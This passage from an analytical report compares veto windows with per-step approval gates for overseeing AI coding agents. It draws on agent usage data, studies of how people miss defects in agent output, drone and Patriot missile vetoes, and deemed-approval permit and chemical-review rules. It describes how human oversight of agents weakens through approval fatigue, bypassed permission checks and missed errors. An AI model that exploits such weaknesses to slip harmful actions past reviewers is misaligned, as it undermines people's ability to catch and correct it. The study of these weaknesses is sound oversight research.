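Anthropic's figures allow a rough estimate of how large the benefit would have to be. Suppose people see and read 60% of a window's notices in time. To stop 13.6% of harmful actions overall, they would have to stop about 23% of the ones they read about, which is more than the testers managed even early in a session. But if a window kept people as alert as the testers were at the start, it would stop about 10% of harmful actions, twice as many as a gate does after its reviewer has clicked through 50 prompts. So a window might stop more harmful actions than a gate in long sessions and fewer in short ones.

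Some people also stop using gates. By June 2026, about 48% of the people who actively used Claude Code from the command line had written standing rules broad enough to let almost any command run, and a quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission checks. In the shared-drive example, which assumed a detection rate of 50%, a window was better than a gate if more than about 45% of companies with a gate would turn it off. At a detection rate of 13.6%, a window stops so few harmful actions that this threshold rises to about 75%. This makes the case for using a window to keep some oversight much weaker.

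### From approving to watching

A veto window suits people who watch the agent and object when something looks wrong. Usage data that Anthropic published in February 2026 suggests that experienced users work this way. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users of Claude Code let it run with every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the work the agent does before handing back to the user.) Anthropic's explanation is that new users approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

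Some of this may have simpler causes. Claude Code asked for manual approval by default at the time. In the study's text, as it appears in The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that part of the rise may come from people changing the settings to suit themselves as they get to know the product. Turns may also contain more actions when the agent doesn't stop for approval. If experienced users' turns contained twice as many actions, 9% per turn would mean fewer interruptions per action than 5% did.

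Users' reasons for interrupting don't suggest that they catch much harm either. In The Decoder's list of the most common reasons, users wanted to correct the agent or supply missing technical context in 32% of cases, and found it slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. Others had already got enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. If the same proportions hold for experienced users, they interrupt to correct the agent or add context in about 3 turns out of 100.

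For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people at a large technology company who use agents daily. Ten often watched the agent to catch mistakes, and one of them had stopped a run after seeing the agent look in the wrong folder. But eleven also switched to other work while they waited, and seven went to their phones or social media. Most found the agent's running record of its steps hard to follow. One interviewee often missed the end of a run despite watching for it, so people could easily miss a notice shown for thirty seconds in the middle of one.

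Watching is also only one replacement for approval. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at the researchers' own company, Microsoft. Besides watching agents in real time, the developers set limits before a run, planned the work with the agent, and reviewed the result afterwards. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found a similar mixture in 18 interviews and a survey of 115 software practitioners, who adjusted their scrutiny to the risk, their trust in the agent and the time they had. Salerno, Gao and colleagues warn toolmakers against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since the approvals may reflect fatigue.

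The data support a move away from approving each step, but not a simple move to watching. This matters for a veto window because a developer who plans to read all the code tomorrow has little reason to look at a notice today, which is a problem if the action can't be undone by then.

### What people miss when they look

Even people who check an agent's work often check the wrong things. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to complete six short programming tasks with an agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed visibly in two, and had a "silent" defect that the supplied checks did not reveal in the other two. The researchers told participants that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code.

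The participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, or 39%. In 65 of the 71 cases they did something beyond running the supplied checks, such as testing the code with an example of their own. But a targeted check produced evidence that could expose the defect in only 35 cases, and in 5 of those they didn't see what the evidence meant. One program, for example, ignored refunds. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would show this, but running the supplied example again might not. Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases where they missed a defect.

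Self-described advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners fixed 17%, but experience with agents made no measurable difference. That is a reason not to assume that Claude Code's experienced users, who interrupt more often, do so at the right moments. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that long use of automation erodes the skills people need to oversee it. If they are right, detection could decline over years as well as over an afternoon. However, this is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from other kinds of automation.

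A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of the 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases come from six people, so the true drop could easily be smaller. If the drop is real, a reviewer who has just seen the agent get something right is less likely to catch a problem in the next notice.

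Better displays don't necessarily help people catch errors. In the last of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies, 12 participants judged finished answers, half of them wrong, using either the agent's ordinary record of its steps or a new interface that listed requirements and assumptions and linked them to the evidence. Accuracy barely changed, from 73% with the ordinary record to 77% with the new interface. Judging by the study's averages, participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the small gain came entirely from rejecting fewer correct answers. They found errors faster with the new interface, in about 230 seconds instead of 271, but were more confident when they accepted a wrong answer.

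A short window can close before a person finds the error. People needed almost four minutes to find an error in a finished answer even with the better display, and Dissanayake and colleagues' participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks in which they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those in which they missed it. A notice about a single command takes less time to judge than a whole program, but a notice about a plan may not.

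Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, came closest to testing a veto rule. They built 16 websites, each with one manipulative design, such as a pre-ticked box that shares the user's data. Each of their 22 participants did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's web agent Operator on the other eight by watching a recording of it at work. Participants could pause the video, or skip ahead to show that they disagreed. Letting it play counted as approval, as silence does under a veto rule, but there was no countdown, and participants had nothing to do but watch.

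Tang and colleagues write that supervision helped people avoid the manipulation in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their table of results shows an improvement in 10, no change in 4 and a worse result in 2. The comparison is with people working alone, so some of the improvement is due to the agent. In an earlier test without supervisors, Operator avoided 11 of the 16 designs by itself and stopped to ask the user about the other 5. Supervised participants avoided nearly all of the 11. On the other 5, they avoided the manipulation 54% of the time on average, compared with 33% for people working alone.

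Participants usually looked closely when the agent asked them something directly. At other times, they tended to accept its actions unless something surprised them. Some looked only at the product the agent had picked and missed tricks elsewhere on the page. A veto notice that names a single action could narrow people's attention in the same way.

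## Operators with seconds to stop an automated weapon

The closest laboratory test of a veto window used simulated weapons rather than AI agents. Cummings and Mitchell ran the experiment at MIT, with each participant supervising four drones on a mission to destroy a list of targets. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) describes the same experiment in more detail, and some of the added detail changes how the results look.

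### Thirty seconds to stop a strike

Most of the twelve participants were air force officers or officer cadets. Each used one of four displays, so each display had only three users. With the simplest, operators read the schedule from a table and armed and fired the weapons themselves. The second display showed the schedule as a coloured timeline, and the third added suggestions for easing busy periods, but the operator still fired the weapons. With the fourth, which corresponds to level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the drones armed and fired automatically. Up to 30 seconds beforehand, a box with a countdown appeared next to the drone's timeline and let the operator veto the action.

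Sometimes headquarters withdrew a target partway through a session, announcing this with a sound and a red message in a chat window. The operator then had to keep the drones from destroying that target. Each operator did one quiet half-hour session with 7 unexpected events and one busy session with 13.

The operators with the veto display did well by most measures. They had the highest average score in the busy session, though it was significantly higher only than that of the group with suggestions. They also understood best what was happening, but were no better than the others at predicting what would happen next. Yet they destroyed more withdrawn targets than the people using either of the two middle displays, so Cummings and Mitchell suspected complacency.

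That suspicion rests on only eight wrong strikes in the whole experiment, and the differences between the displays were far from statistically significant (p = 0.88). The operators who fired by hand destroyed more withdrawn targets than any other group, so it isn't clear that automating the firing made people more careless.

Workload made a clearer difference. Across all four displays, wrong strikes rose from one in the quiet session to seven in the busy one. Each operator nominally faced two withdrawn targets in the quiet session and three in the busy one, so the rate rose from about 4% of opportunities to 19%, a significant difference.

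The operators with the veto display seldom used the veto box. In 8 of the 13 cases where they correctly cancelled an arming or firing, they removed the target from the drone's plan instead of using the box, although this took more steps. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan see this as evidence that the operators understood the problem and weren't clicking by reflex. It may also be because the box showed which target the drone would hit and when, but not that headquarters had withdrawn the target. Operators who had read the message from headquarters could remove the target straight away, and the box wouldn't alert those who had missed it.

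The veto rule didn't seem to leave these operators with spare attention. They were about as slow to answer questions during the mission as the people who fired by hand, and slower than those with the middle displays. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan think keeping track of events takes more mental effort when someone else is controlling them.

The finding that the veto group followed events best is also less certain than it first appears. Cummings and Mitchell say it came from the operators' answers to those questions. According to the fuller report, however, the answers disagreed with observers' ratings, so the researchers dropped them and used the ratings instead. An observer may give a higher rating to someone who has few buttons to press and looks calm.

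### Consent also fails under pressure

Other drone experiments have found an advantage for asking first. Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) compared the two rules with people controlling up to four simulated drones. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) reviews such experiments and reports better performance, awareness and trust when the system asks for consent. But Cummings and Mitchell note that a follow-up study by Ruff's group found no difference.

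Asking for consent can also lead to approval fatigue. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues describe an experiment by Dunlap in which operators had to accept or reject the drones' proposals. The proposals were usually right, so the operators got used to accepting them, and the operators destroyed more non-targets when there was more automation.

In *Teammates Instead of Tools* (Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, 2022), 41 people checked the labels that four drones had given the soldiers in their photographs. Participants left more of the drones' mistakes uncorrected under a "veto" rule than when they had to confirm each label. Overall accuracy hardly differed, at 88.5% and 89.1%, because the drones mislabelled only 2 of the 24 targets they found on each mission. Overall accuracy can therefore be high even when people miss most of the mistakes they are there to catch. This "veto" rule was level 7,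 however, because the drones recorded their labels first and people could change them afterwards, with no countdown.

The best evidence that consent can fail comes from airline pilots. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. In each descent, either an instruction contained incompatible goals or the plane's automation was about to carry it out wrongly. The automation needed the pilot's consent, but the pilots often missed these conflicts, especially under time pressure, and approved the action. They were most likely to miss the automation's errors when it did more than they expected.

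In *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, Olson (1999) found that pilots with high trust in air traffic control detected fewer conflicts, and so did pilots with little trust in the automation. Distrusting the automation doesn't help a pilot much if they can't tell what it is about to do.

The 206 airline pilots surveyed in *Automation management strategies* strongly preferred automation that waits for their consent, mainly because it leaves them in control. They became more willing to let it act on its own when a task was less critical, which is reasonable. But they also became more willing when they were short of time or overloaded, the conditions in which people have the most trouble spotting a mistake.

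More time does not always help, though. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, participants judged faces with help from a simulated recognition system. When the system was wrong, its answer reduced their accuracy by 44% under high time pressure and 31% under low pressure. That difference was not significant, partly because the system made only two errors in each condition. Most participants failed to overturn its errors even when they had longer to decide.

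Reviewers who do have time must still decide when to step in. Dekker and Woods studied this problem with air traffic controllers, pilots and dispatchers in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*. In the system they tested, aircraft would choose more of their own routes and controllers would step in only for exceptions. A controller who steps in early has little evidence that anything is wrong, but one who waits for better evidence may have too little time to fix it.

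### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is an American air-defence system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In a 2017 account published by CNAS, a Washington think tank, a psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s describes a semi-automatic mode, in which people decide whether to fire, and an automatic mode, in which the system can fire with little human involvement. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly jets, killing three people. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues present both shootdowns as failures of a veto rule that gave operators about 15 seconds to object, but the official account of the first shootdown describes something else.

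On the night of 22 March, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710*, a summary of the British inquiry, the Patriot computer classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The jet did not answer an electronic request to identify itself. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they launched a missile that killed both airmen. This was a failure of approval, much like those of Olson and Sarter's pilots, because a person fired on the computer's advice.

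FlightGlobal (2004) describes the battery as operating in "autonomous mode", meaning that it was working independently of other units, not that it was firing automatically. Its communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew couldn't see the wider picture of the airspace that other units had.

The crew did what the Army had taught them. Caplin (2004), then a junior defence minister, told Parliament that they had followed their rules of engagement for self-defence. The inquiry criticised those rules, along with training that taught crews to react quickly and engage early. It also found that the computer's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were far too broad, because they covered missiles from around the world rather than only those Iraq was known to have. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

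The second shootdown, of a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, comes closer to a failed veto. According to Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the system mistook the jet for a ballistic missile. Headquarters told a battery to bring its launchers from standby to ready, which those involved saw as preparation. But the battery was in automatic mode and fired as soon as the launchers were ready. On this account, the crew could have stopped the launch but had practically no time to do so. Scharre's version is not an official finding, so the firing mode is less certain than in the Tornado case.

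The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. It found that the system's operating protocol was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. SpaceNews reported the board's view that Patriot had too much autonomy and that troops should have had a greater role in choosing targets. The troops may not have been ready for that role. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing that acknowledged operators had spent 12 years training mainly against ballistic missiles and had lost some of the skills needed to keep track of aircraft.

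The board also gave figures that show how hard the crews' task was. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the 30 days it examined, while Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles. Shooting down two friendly jets works out at about one in 20,000 sorties, which would look like an excellent error rate in a test. But because almost everything in the sky was friendly, those two jets made up 18% of Patriot's 11 engagements. (Nor were they the only mistakes. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* mentions a third jet, which bombed a Patriot radar after the system wrongly tracked it.)

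Even with 18% of engagements going wrong, firing unless someone objects could still be a better default than holding fire until someone approves. If the nine ballistic missiles would otherwise have killed more than three people in total, firing in all 11 cases led to fewer deaths than never firing would have. But the Army had better options than either, such as narrower criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which could have spared the Tornado without slowing the response to ballistic missiles.

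### Why rare threats are easy to miss

Friendly aircraft were common, but the crews rarely encountered one that the computer had labelled a missile. People are worse at finding things they seldom encounter. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to look for tools among other objects in cluttered images. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. They also gave up searching sooner when tools were rare.

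Their eyesight didn't have to get any worse for this to happen. Suppose each image gives the searcher an impression of how likely it is to contain a target. On a numerical scale, the impressions average 0 for images without a target and d for images with one, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The searcher says "yes" whenever the impression is above some threshold. If a miss is as costly as a false alarm, and a share p of the images contain a target, the best threshold is

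d/2 + ln((1 − p)/p)/d.

With d = 3, a searcher who uses this threshold misses 7% of targets when p is 50%, and 51% when p is 1%. The images are equally clear in both cases, but the searcher needs a stronger impression to say "yes" when targets are rare. The people in the experiment behaved as if they had moved part of the way towards the higher threshold.

Unequal harms can cancel this out. If a miss were 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, the best threshold at 1% would be the same as it was at 50%. But a reviewer may not feel that difference. Someone who wrongly stops an agent has to deal with the interruption immediately, whereas the harm from a missed mistake may turn up weeks later or fall on somebody else.

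In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff interpreted the experiment differently. They argued that many of the misses were slips, in which people used to answering "no" pressed the key too quickly, then realised they had seen the target. When Fleck and Mitroff let participants correct their last answer, much of the effect disappeared.

In *Even in Correctable Search, Some Types of Rare Targets Are Frequently Missed*, Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) let participants correct their answers as they searched images resembling X-rays of luggage. Participants still missed many of the rare targets. The chance to correct an answer helps only people who noticed the target but answered too fast.

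A veto window can give users a chance to correct a hasty click if the countdown keeps running after they dismiss the notice and they can still object. They lose that chance if dismissing the notice makes the agent act immediately.

### Planting false threats

Airports deal with the rarity of real threats partly by inserting a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag, a method known as threat image projection. After the screener marks the bag as suspicious or lets it pass, the machine reveals that the threat was fictional. This gives screeners regular practice and shows them misses they would otherwise never learn about.

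In the model above, with d = 3, a searcher would miss 99% of targets if one bag in 100,000 contained one. If planted targets raised the rate to one bag in 50, the searcher would miss 42%. Real screeners have far more reason to avoid a miss than this model assumes, so the figures show only the direction of the effect.

The best evidence that practice with frequent threats and feedback helps screeners comes from *Prevalence Effects in Newly Trained Airport Checkpoint Screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013), which tested 125 new American screeners on simulated bags. In the first three blocks, at most 5% of the bags contained a threat, and the screeners got no feedback. In the fourth, half the bags contained a threat, and the screeners learned whether each answer was right. The final block was like the first three. The screeners detected a larger share of threats when threats were common,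 and they did better in the final block than in the first three.

Some of that improvement could come from practice. The experiment also showed threats in a concentrated burst, whereas planted images at a checkpoint appear occasionally over a whole shift. It is much harder to establish whether these occasional images improve detection of real threats, because airports seldom learn about the ones they missed.

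Planted threats are more clearly useful for measuring performance. If an airport plants 200 images and its screeners catch 150, their detection rate for those images is 75%. But screeners may come to recognise the stock pictures, and their rate for real weapons will then be lower.

A company could test a veto window in the same way, by occasionally sending reviewers notice of a harmful action that the software will never carry out. Anthropic did something similar with an approval gate, showing each tester one dangerous command. With a veto window, the company would also need to record whether the reviewer opened the notice, so that it could separate the response rate from the detection rate.

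## Building permits granted when the authority misses its deadline

Under a rule called deemed approval, a building permit counts as granted if the planning authority misses its deadline. Legislators adopted the rule mainly to speed up slow authorities. Authorities usually have weeks to stop a harmful project, and reviewing applications is part of their job. Permits therefore show how a veto window works when the reviewers have staff, expertise and a duty to answer, which few users of AI agents have.

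### California's 60 days

Under California's Permit Streamlining Act of 1977, the agency first checks a permit application for missing information. If it doesn't respond in time, the application counts as complete. The agency then decides what review the project needs under the California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA). If it rules that the project is exempt, it has 60 days to approve or refuse the permit. If it does neither, the permit is deemed approved.

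An appeal court opinion by Jones (2006), in *Mahon v. County of San Mateo*, shows how little automatic approval could help an applicant. In February 1999 Thomas Mahon applied to build a house on each of two neighbouring lots. San Mateo County ruled both projects exempt, and its staff approved them within the 60 days. In October the staff realised that nobody had mailed notices to the neighbours, so they cancelled the approvals and sent the notices. Neighbours objected that the houses were too large. Staff approved one of the houses again, the neighbours appealed, and in August 2001 the county's Board of Supervisors sent the matter back to the Planning Commission to consider a redesign. In 2004 Mahon's lawyer told the county that the permits had been approved by law when it missed its 60-day deadline, perhaps as early as October 2001.

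Nobody disputed that the county had missed the deadline, but Mahon still lost. Since 1987 the Act had allowed deemed approval only if "the public notice required by law" had taken place. The county's notices gave the location and size of the houses and a date for comments. They didn't warn that the permits would count as approved if the county failed to act, and the court held that this warning was necessary. The neighbours had known about the houses and objected to them for years, but they couldn't have learned from the notices that a delay could get the permits approved.

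Mahon argued that agencies could now escape the rule by leaving out the warning. The court replied that applicants could send the notice themselves if they told the agency seven days ahead. The agency then had 60 days from the date of the notice to decide. This protected neighbours but greatly weakened the penalty, because applicants had to alert the project's opponents and give the late agency two more months in which it could refuse. Cox Castle's *Reducing Red Tape*, a law firm's summary of later reforms, describes this route as uncertain, cumbersome and rarely used.

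### What changed in 2025

The housing law AB 130, which took effect on 30 June 2025, abolished the extra notice and the final 60 days. A project is now approved automatically when the agency misses its deadline, according to a memo to local planning directors, *AB 130 and Coastal Commission Appeals When Projects Are Deemed Approved* (Huckelbridge, 2025). The current text of FindLaw's *California Code, Government Code* no longer contains the condition that defeated Mahon. AB 130 also set a 60-day limit for "ministerial" projects, which an agency must approve if they meet fixed rules (Ashe, Brundy and colleagues, 2025).

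For many other projects, an agency can still delay the start of the clock, because it begins only once the agency has settled the environmental question. Mahon's projects were unusual because they were exempt from the outset. Ellinwood, in *The "deemed approved" remedy for untimely processing must give heads up*, notes that agencies frequently adopt the environmental document at the meeting where they approve the project, so the clock starts and stops the same evening. CEQA has its own deadlines, but the courts have treated them as guidelines because the law attaches no consequence to missing them.

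AB 130 partly closes this gap for housing. It exempts many housing projects in built-up areas from CEQA, and the agency must decide on them within 30 days of finishing its consultation with Native American tribes. Holland & Knight (2025) estimates that the consultation takes 60 days if no tribe asks to take part and about 135 if one does, so a decision is due roughly three to six months after the application is complete. DLA Piper (2025) thinks the new exemptions may let developers make better use of the Act.

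Removing the notice condition may also revive a constitutional problem. Jones recounts that the legislature added the condition after a case in which neighbours had received no notice of a project. In 1989 a court then held the original Act unconstitutional insofar as it approved projects without notice and a hearing for affected landowners. The Act still preserves an agency's duty to give notice before acting on a permit. But a deemed approval occurs because the agency hasn't acted, so neighbours could again find out too late.

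Opponents of a coastal permit can still appeal it to the state's Coastal Commission after a deemed approval, if it is of a kind that can be appealed there. The local government must report the approval within seven days of determining that it has happened. The report therefore depends on an office that has just missed a deadline, although Huckelbridge adds that applicants must report the approval too.

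### How authorities manage the clock

The Netherlands had a similar rule for building permits and then, from 2010, for many of the "environmental permits" that replaced them, which cover building and other changes to a site. An authority had eight weeks to decide and could extend this by six. Authorities often did so, according to *De Lex silencio positivo vervalt in de nieuwe Omgevingswet* (2021), a newsletter from the law firm VBK. A request for missing information also paused the decision period until the applicant replied.

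For an official evaluation, *Evaluatie van een drietal versnellingsinstrumenten uit de Awb*, Schueler, Blekemolen and colleagues (2013) surveyed 253 public bodies and held 16 interviews. Some respondents said that, to gain time, authorities had become more likely to ask for information they didn't need, or to claim without good reason that events beyond their control had delayed them. An authority can also ask the applicant to agree to pause the deadline. Schueler and colleagues suspect that applicants often agree only to stay on good terms with the office whose permit they need.

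Much of the work took place before the formal application. *Vragen van het lid Welzijn (Nieuw Sociaal Contract) aan de Minister* (2025), housing minister Keijzer's written answers to the MP Welzijn, cites a study of permits under the old rule. Preliminary consultation took 82 days on average, and the ordinary procedure took 49.5 days, just inside the eight-week limit. If a project took the average time at both stages, the deadline applied to less than 40% of the wait.

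Dutch authorities probably hold preliminary consultations and take extensions more because of complicated projects and staff shortages than for fear of a permit being granted automatically if they miss the deadline. The Netherlands abolished deemed approval for environmental permits in 2024. In *Onderzoek omgevingsvergunning*, an evaluation of the new permit system, most authorities reported holding preliminary consultations about as often as before, and many still regularly took the six-week extension.

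American agencies have other ways to gain time. Minnesota gives agencies 60 days to decide on zoning requests, and they can add up to 60 more by giving the applicant written reasons. Under section 401 of the Clean Water Act, a state loses its authority over a federally licensed project, such as a dam, if it doesn't act on a request within a year. The company that owned a group of dams on the Klamath River withdrew and refiled the same request every year for more than a decade, with the agreement of California and Oregon. A tribe downstream challenged the arrangement, and in *Hoopa Valley Tribe v. FERC* (2019), a federal appeals court held that the states had waived their authority.

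An authority can also issue a protective denial, a refusal meant mainly to avoid missing the deadline. Schueler and colleagues heard of these in their survey, and experts they consulted described authorities refusing an application on the last day to be safe. Officials interviewed for *Onderzoek omgevingsvergunning*, however, said that under a strict deadline they sometimes refused a project because they had no time left to help the applicant improve it.

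This evidence doesn't establish how common protective denials were or whether refusals rose overall, but the Dutch figures do set an upper limit. According to Welzijn and Keijzer, just over 90% of applications to municipalities under the old rule led to a permit. Protective denials therefore made up fewer than one in ten applications, and the true share must be much lower, because some projects deserved refusal. Texas makes such denials harder to issue. Under its 2019 law on subdivision plats (maps that divide land into building lots), an authority that disapproves a plat must give written reasons and cite the rule the plat breaks.

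### How many permits went through by silence

Dutch municipalities seem to have granted few permits by missing the deadline. In *Vragen van het lid Van Bemmel (PVV) aan de minister* (2011), the Dutch infrastructure minister gave provisional figures from a survey of municipalities. They had granted 21,836 environmental permits since the new permit was introduced, 331 of them (1.5%) because they missed the deadline. About half of the municipalities that answered had done this at least once.

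The true share of permits granted by default was probably higher. Schueler and colleagues point out that authorities and applicants can both overlook such a permit. If the authority then issues an ordinary permit a week late, the applicant starts building and nobody notices that a permit already existed. Even if the true share were several times higher, these reviewers still answered far more often than the 60% assumed in the shared-drive example. They had weeks to answer, and the applicant was waiting for a reply.

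Officials had sometimes looked at an application before letting the deadline pass. Many municipalities told the minister that they first considered how serious a silent permit would be and set their priorities accordingly. The permits they let through were generally for simple projects that they expected to approve anyway. This is a sensible way to use a veto window when staff are short, provided that the first check is good enough to catch the risky cases. The minister disliked the practice, mostly because applicants had to wait longer before they could use a silent permit.

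Since October 2007, France has generally treated a building permit as granted if the authority misses its deadline, with about ten exceptions, according to a government answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament. A member of parliament complained that understaffed offices in parts of the Moselle region were letting many permits through this way, often ones they should have refused. The government replied that its software could not produce figures for such small areas.

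The French government has also argued, in another answer published by the Assemblée nationale, that a silent permit does not necessarily mean that nobody examined the project. Where state officials handle applications for a municipality, they send the mayor a draft decision at least eight days before the deadline. But if the draft is a refusal and the mayor doesn't send it to the applicant on time, the project can still go ahead.

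A French law of November 2013 extended the principle to many other dealings with the state. In a later report, the Sénat, the upper house, called for an audit of the reform and for fewer exceptions.

### Do authorities ignore deadlines without a penalty?

Supporters of deemed approval say that they do, and CEQA's own deadlines are a good example. The Dutch survey also gives them some support. About 30% of the public bodies that answered thought deemed approval had sped up decisions, 50% thought it hadn't, and the rest didn't know. Only 4% thought that letting applicants go to court over late decisions had sped them up.

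The difference may come from who has to act. Applicants seldom go to court or claim the penalty payments that Dutch law provides for late decisions, partly because many don't know about them and partly because they don't want to annoy the authority. Deemed approval doesn't require applicants to confront the authority. Schueler and colleagues concluded that deemed approval had a fairly strong preventive effect, because officials feared being responsible for a harmful permit. But they relied on what people told them, since they had no measurements from before and after the rule.

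The end of the rule in 2024 might have provided a better test, but the available figures cover different permits:

| Permits | If the authority was late | How many were late |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental permits, 2010–11 | The permit was granted | 1.5% of permits granted |
| Environmental permits handled by municipalities, mid-2024 to early 2025 | The applicant kept waiting | 17% to 22% of applications settled, leaving out refusals and withdrawals |
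| Technical building permits, 2025 | The applicant kept waiting | Under 5% |

The second row is only weak evidence against abolition, because it comes from a small survey (36 municipalities in the last quarter). Officials were also getting used to a new law at the time, and the short procedure now covered more kinds of project. *Onderzoek omgevingsvergunning* concluded that there was too little information to tell whether abolition had caused more missed deadlines. But some officials said the old rule had pushed them to start difficult applications earlier and prioritise those close to their deadline.

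Authorities decided more than 95% of the applications in the last row on time, even though silence would not have meant approval. They could still face penalty payments, but this is evidence against the claim that authorities ignore deadlines unless silence means approval. The rule probably sped up some offices, but there is no good evidence that it made permits much faster overall.

Penalty payments can also encourage abuse, because the money goes to the person who made the request. Some people sent Dutch authorities large numbers of freedom-of-information requests in the hope of late replies. Schueler and colleagues found that this was costing the authorities a lot of money, and discussed paying the penalties into a special fund instead. A proposer who profits from a missed deadline has a reason to overload the reviewer. Some respondents reported similar behaviour under deemed approval,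 with applicants obstructing the process in the hope of a silent permit.

### Who bears the harm

When an authority misses its deadline, a building extension that blocks the neighbours' light can go ahead, and the official responsible loses far less than they do. Dutch law therefore added a second window, in which neighbours could object. The authority had to announce a permit granted this way within two weeks and state that it had been issued automatically by law. Neighbours then had six weeks to object, and an environmental permit took effect only after that period or, if someone objected, after a decision on the objection. The authority could also add conditions or withdraw the permit to prevent serious harm, though under the general rules it had to compensate the applicant.

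These safeguards made mistakes easier to reverse, but they also made silent permits less useful. Three advisers interviewed by Schueler and colleagues told clients not to start work relying on one, and banks often refused to accept them. Neighbours also had difficulty, because a silent permit is unwritten and so contains no reasons for them to challenge. In France, the prefect, who represents the state locally, can check whether a silent permit is lawful, but only after learning that it exists. The prefect's time limit for challenging the permit runs from the date when the prefect could have known about it, according to a government answer published by the Assemblée nationale.

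The formula from the shared-drive example gives a rough idea of when approval by silence is worth these risks. Suppose 10% of applications are harmful, about the share that did not lead to a permit under the old Dutch rule. Approving by default then has a lower expected loss than blocking by default if a wrong permit does less than nine times as much harm as wrongly blocking a good project. A garden shed probably meets that test, which fits what municipalities did in 2011. The test is harder to meet for larger projects, especially since a late authority usually delays a good project rather than blocking it permanently.

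The Dutch government dropped the rule in 2024 mostly because of these harder cases. It had extended the short procedure to more activities, and European law requires a prior assessment of some of them. The new law also gave authorities more discretion to weigh competing interests, and nobody weighs them when a permit is granted by default. Such a permit could also have allowed projects that departed from local plans and damaged national or provincial interests.

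In 2025 a housing advisory group recommended bringing the rule back for housing projects. Keijzer refused, even though European law would have allowed it for purely technical building permits. For housing, the Netherlands now requires those permits only for buildings such as blocks of flats. The government considered it too risky to allow one to be built without first checking the design against the technical rules.

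## Chemicals and drug trials cleared unless the regulator objects

Two American regulators have used veto windows for products that can injure people. Until 2016 a company could start making a new chemical 90 days after notifying the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), unless the agency acted. A company can still start testing a new drug on people 30 days after filing with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), unless the agency orders a delay, called a clinical hold.

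EPA let most chemicals through without any finding on their safety, whereas FDA's procedures call for a team to review every filing. In 2016 Congress replaced EPA's veto window with a requirement for approval, so the same agency can be compared under both defaults. The comparison is messy because Congress changed several other rules on the same day.

### Ninety days to object to a chemical

Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act in 1976 to catch dangerous chemicals before companies made them. *Three Years After* (McLean, 2020) traces the idea to a 1971 White House report, which argued that the population should no longer be "used as a laboratory". A Senate committee listed PCBs, asbestos and the fluorocarbons that damage the ozone layer among the chemicals that existing laws had failed to control.

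According to EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA*, the agency issued risk determinations for about 20% of submissions before 2016. It "dropped" the other 80% from further review, and the companies could go ahead.

EPA had looked closely at some of the chemicals it dropped. EPA's *New Chemical Program Statistics Prior to June 22, 2016* shows that companies filed 1,883 standard notices in the fiscal years 2013 to 2015. In those years EPA issued 98 consent orders, which set conditions on how a company may make or use a chemical, and companies withdrew 171 notices when faced with EPA action. EPA also wrote 383 rules requiring companies to notify it before they used a chemical in a significant new way. Many of these rules covered dropped chemicals, so EPA had examined those chemicals closely enough to worry about other uses. But EPA did not have to find that a chemical was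 safe before dropping it, and the figures can't show how many harmful ones it missed.

The 90-day limit was also flexible. When the law changed, EPA was reviewing 334 notices and had paused the clock on 199 of them at the companies' request. It had tentatively found a possible risk in 115 of these cases and wanted a closer look at the other 84. A company that knew EPA might restrict its chemical had a reason to allow more time, much like the Dutch applicants who agreed to pause their permit deadlines.

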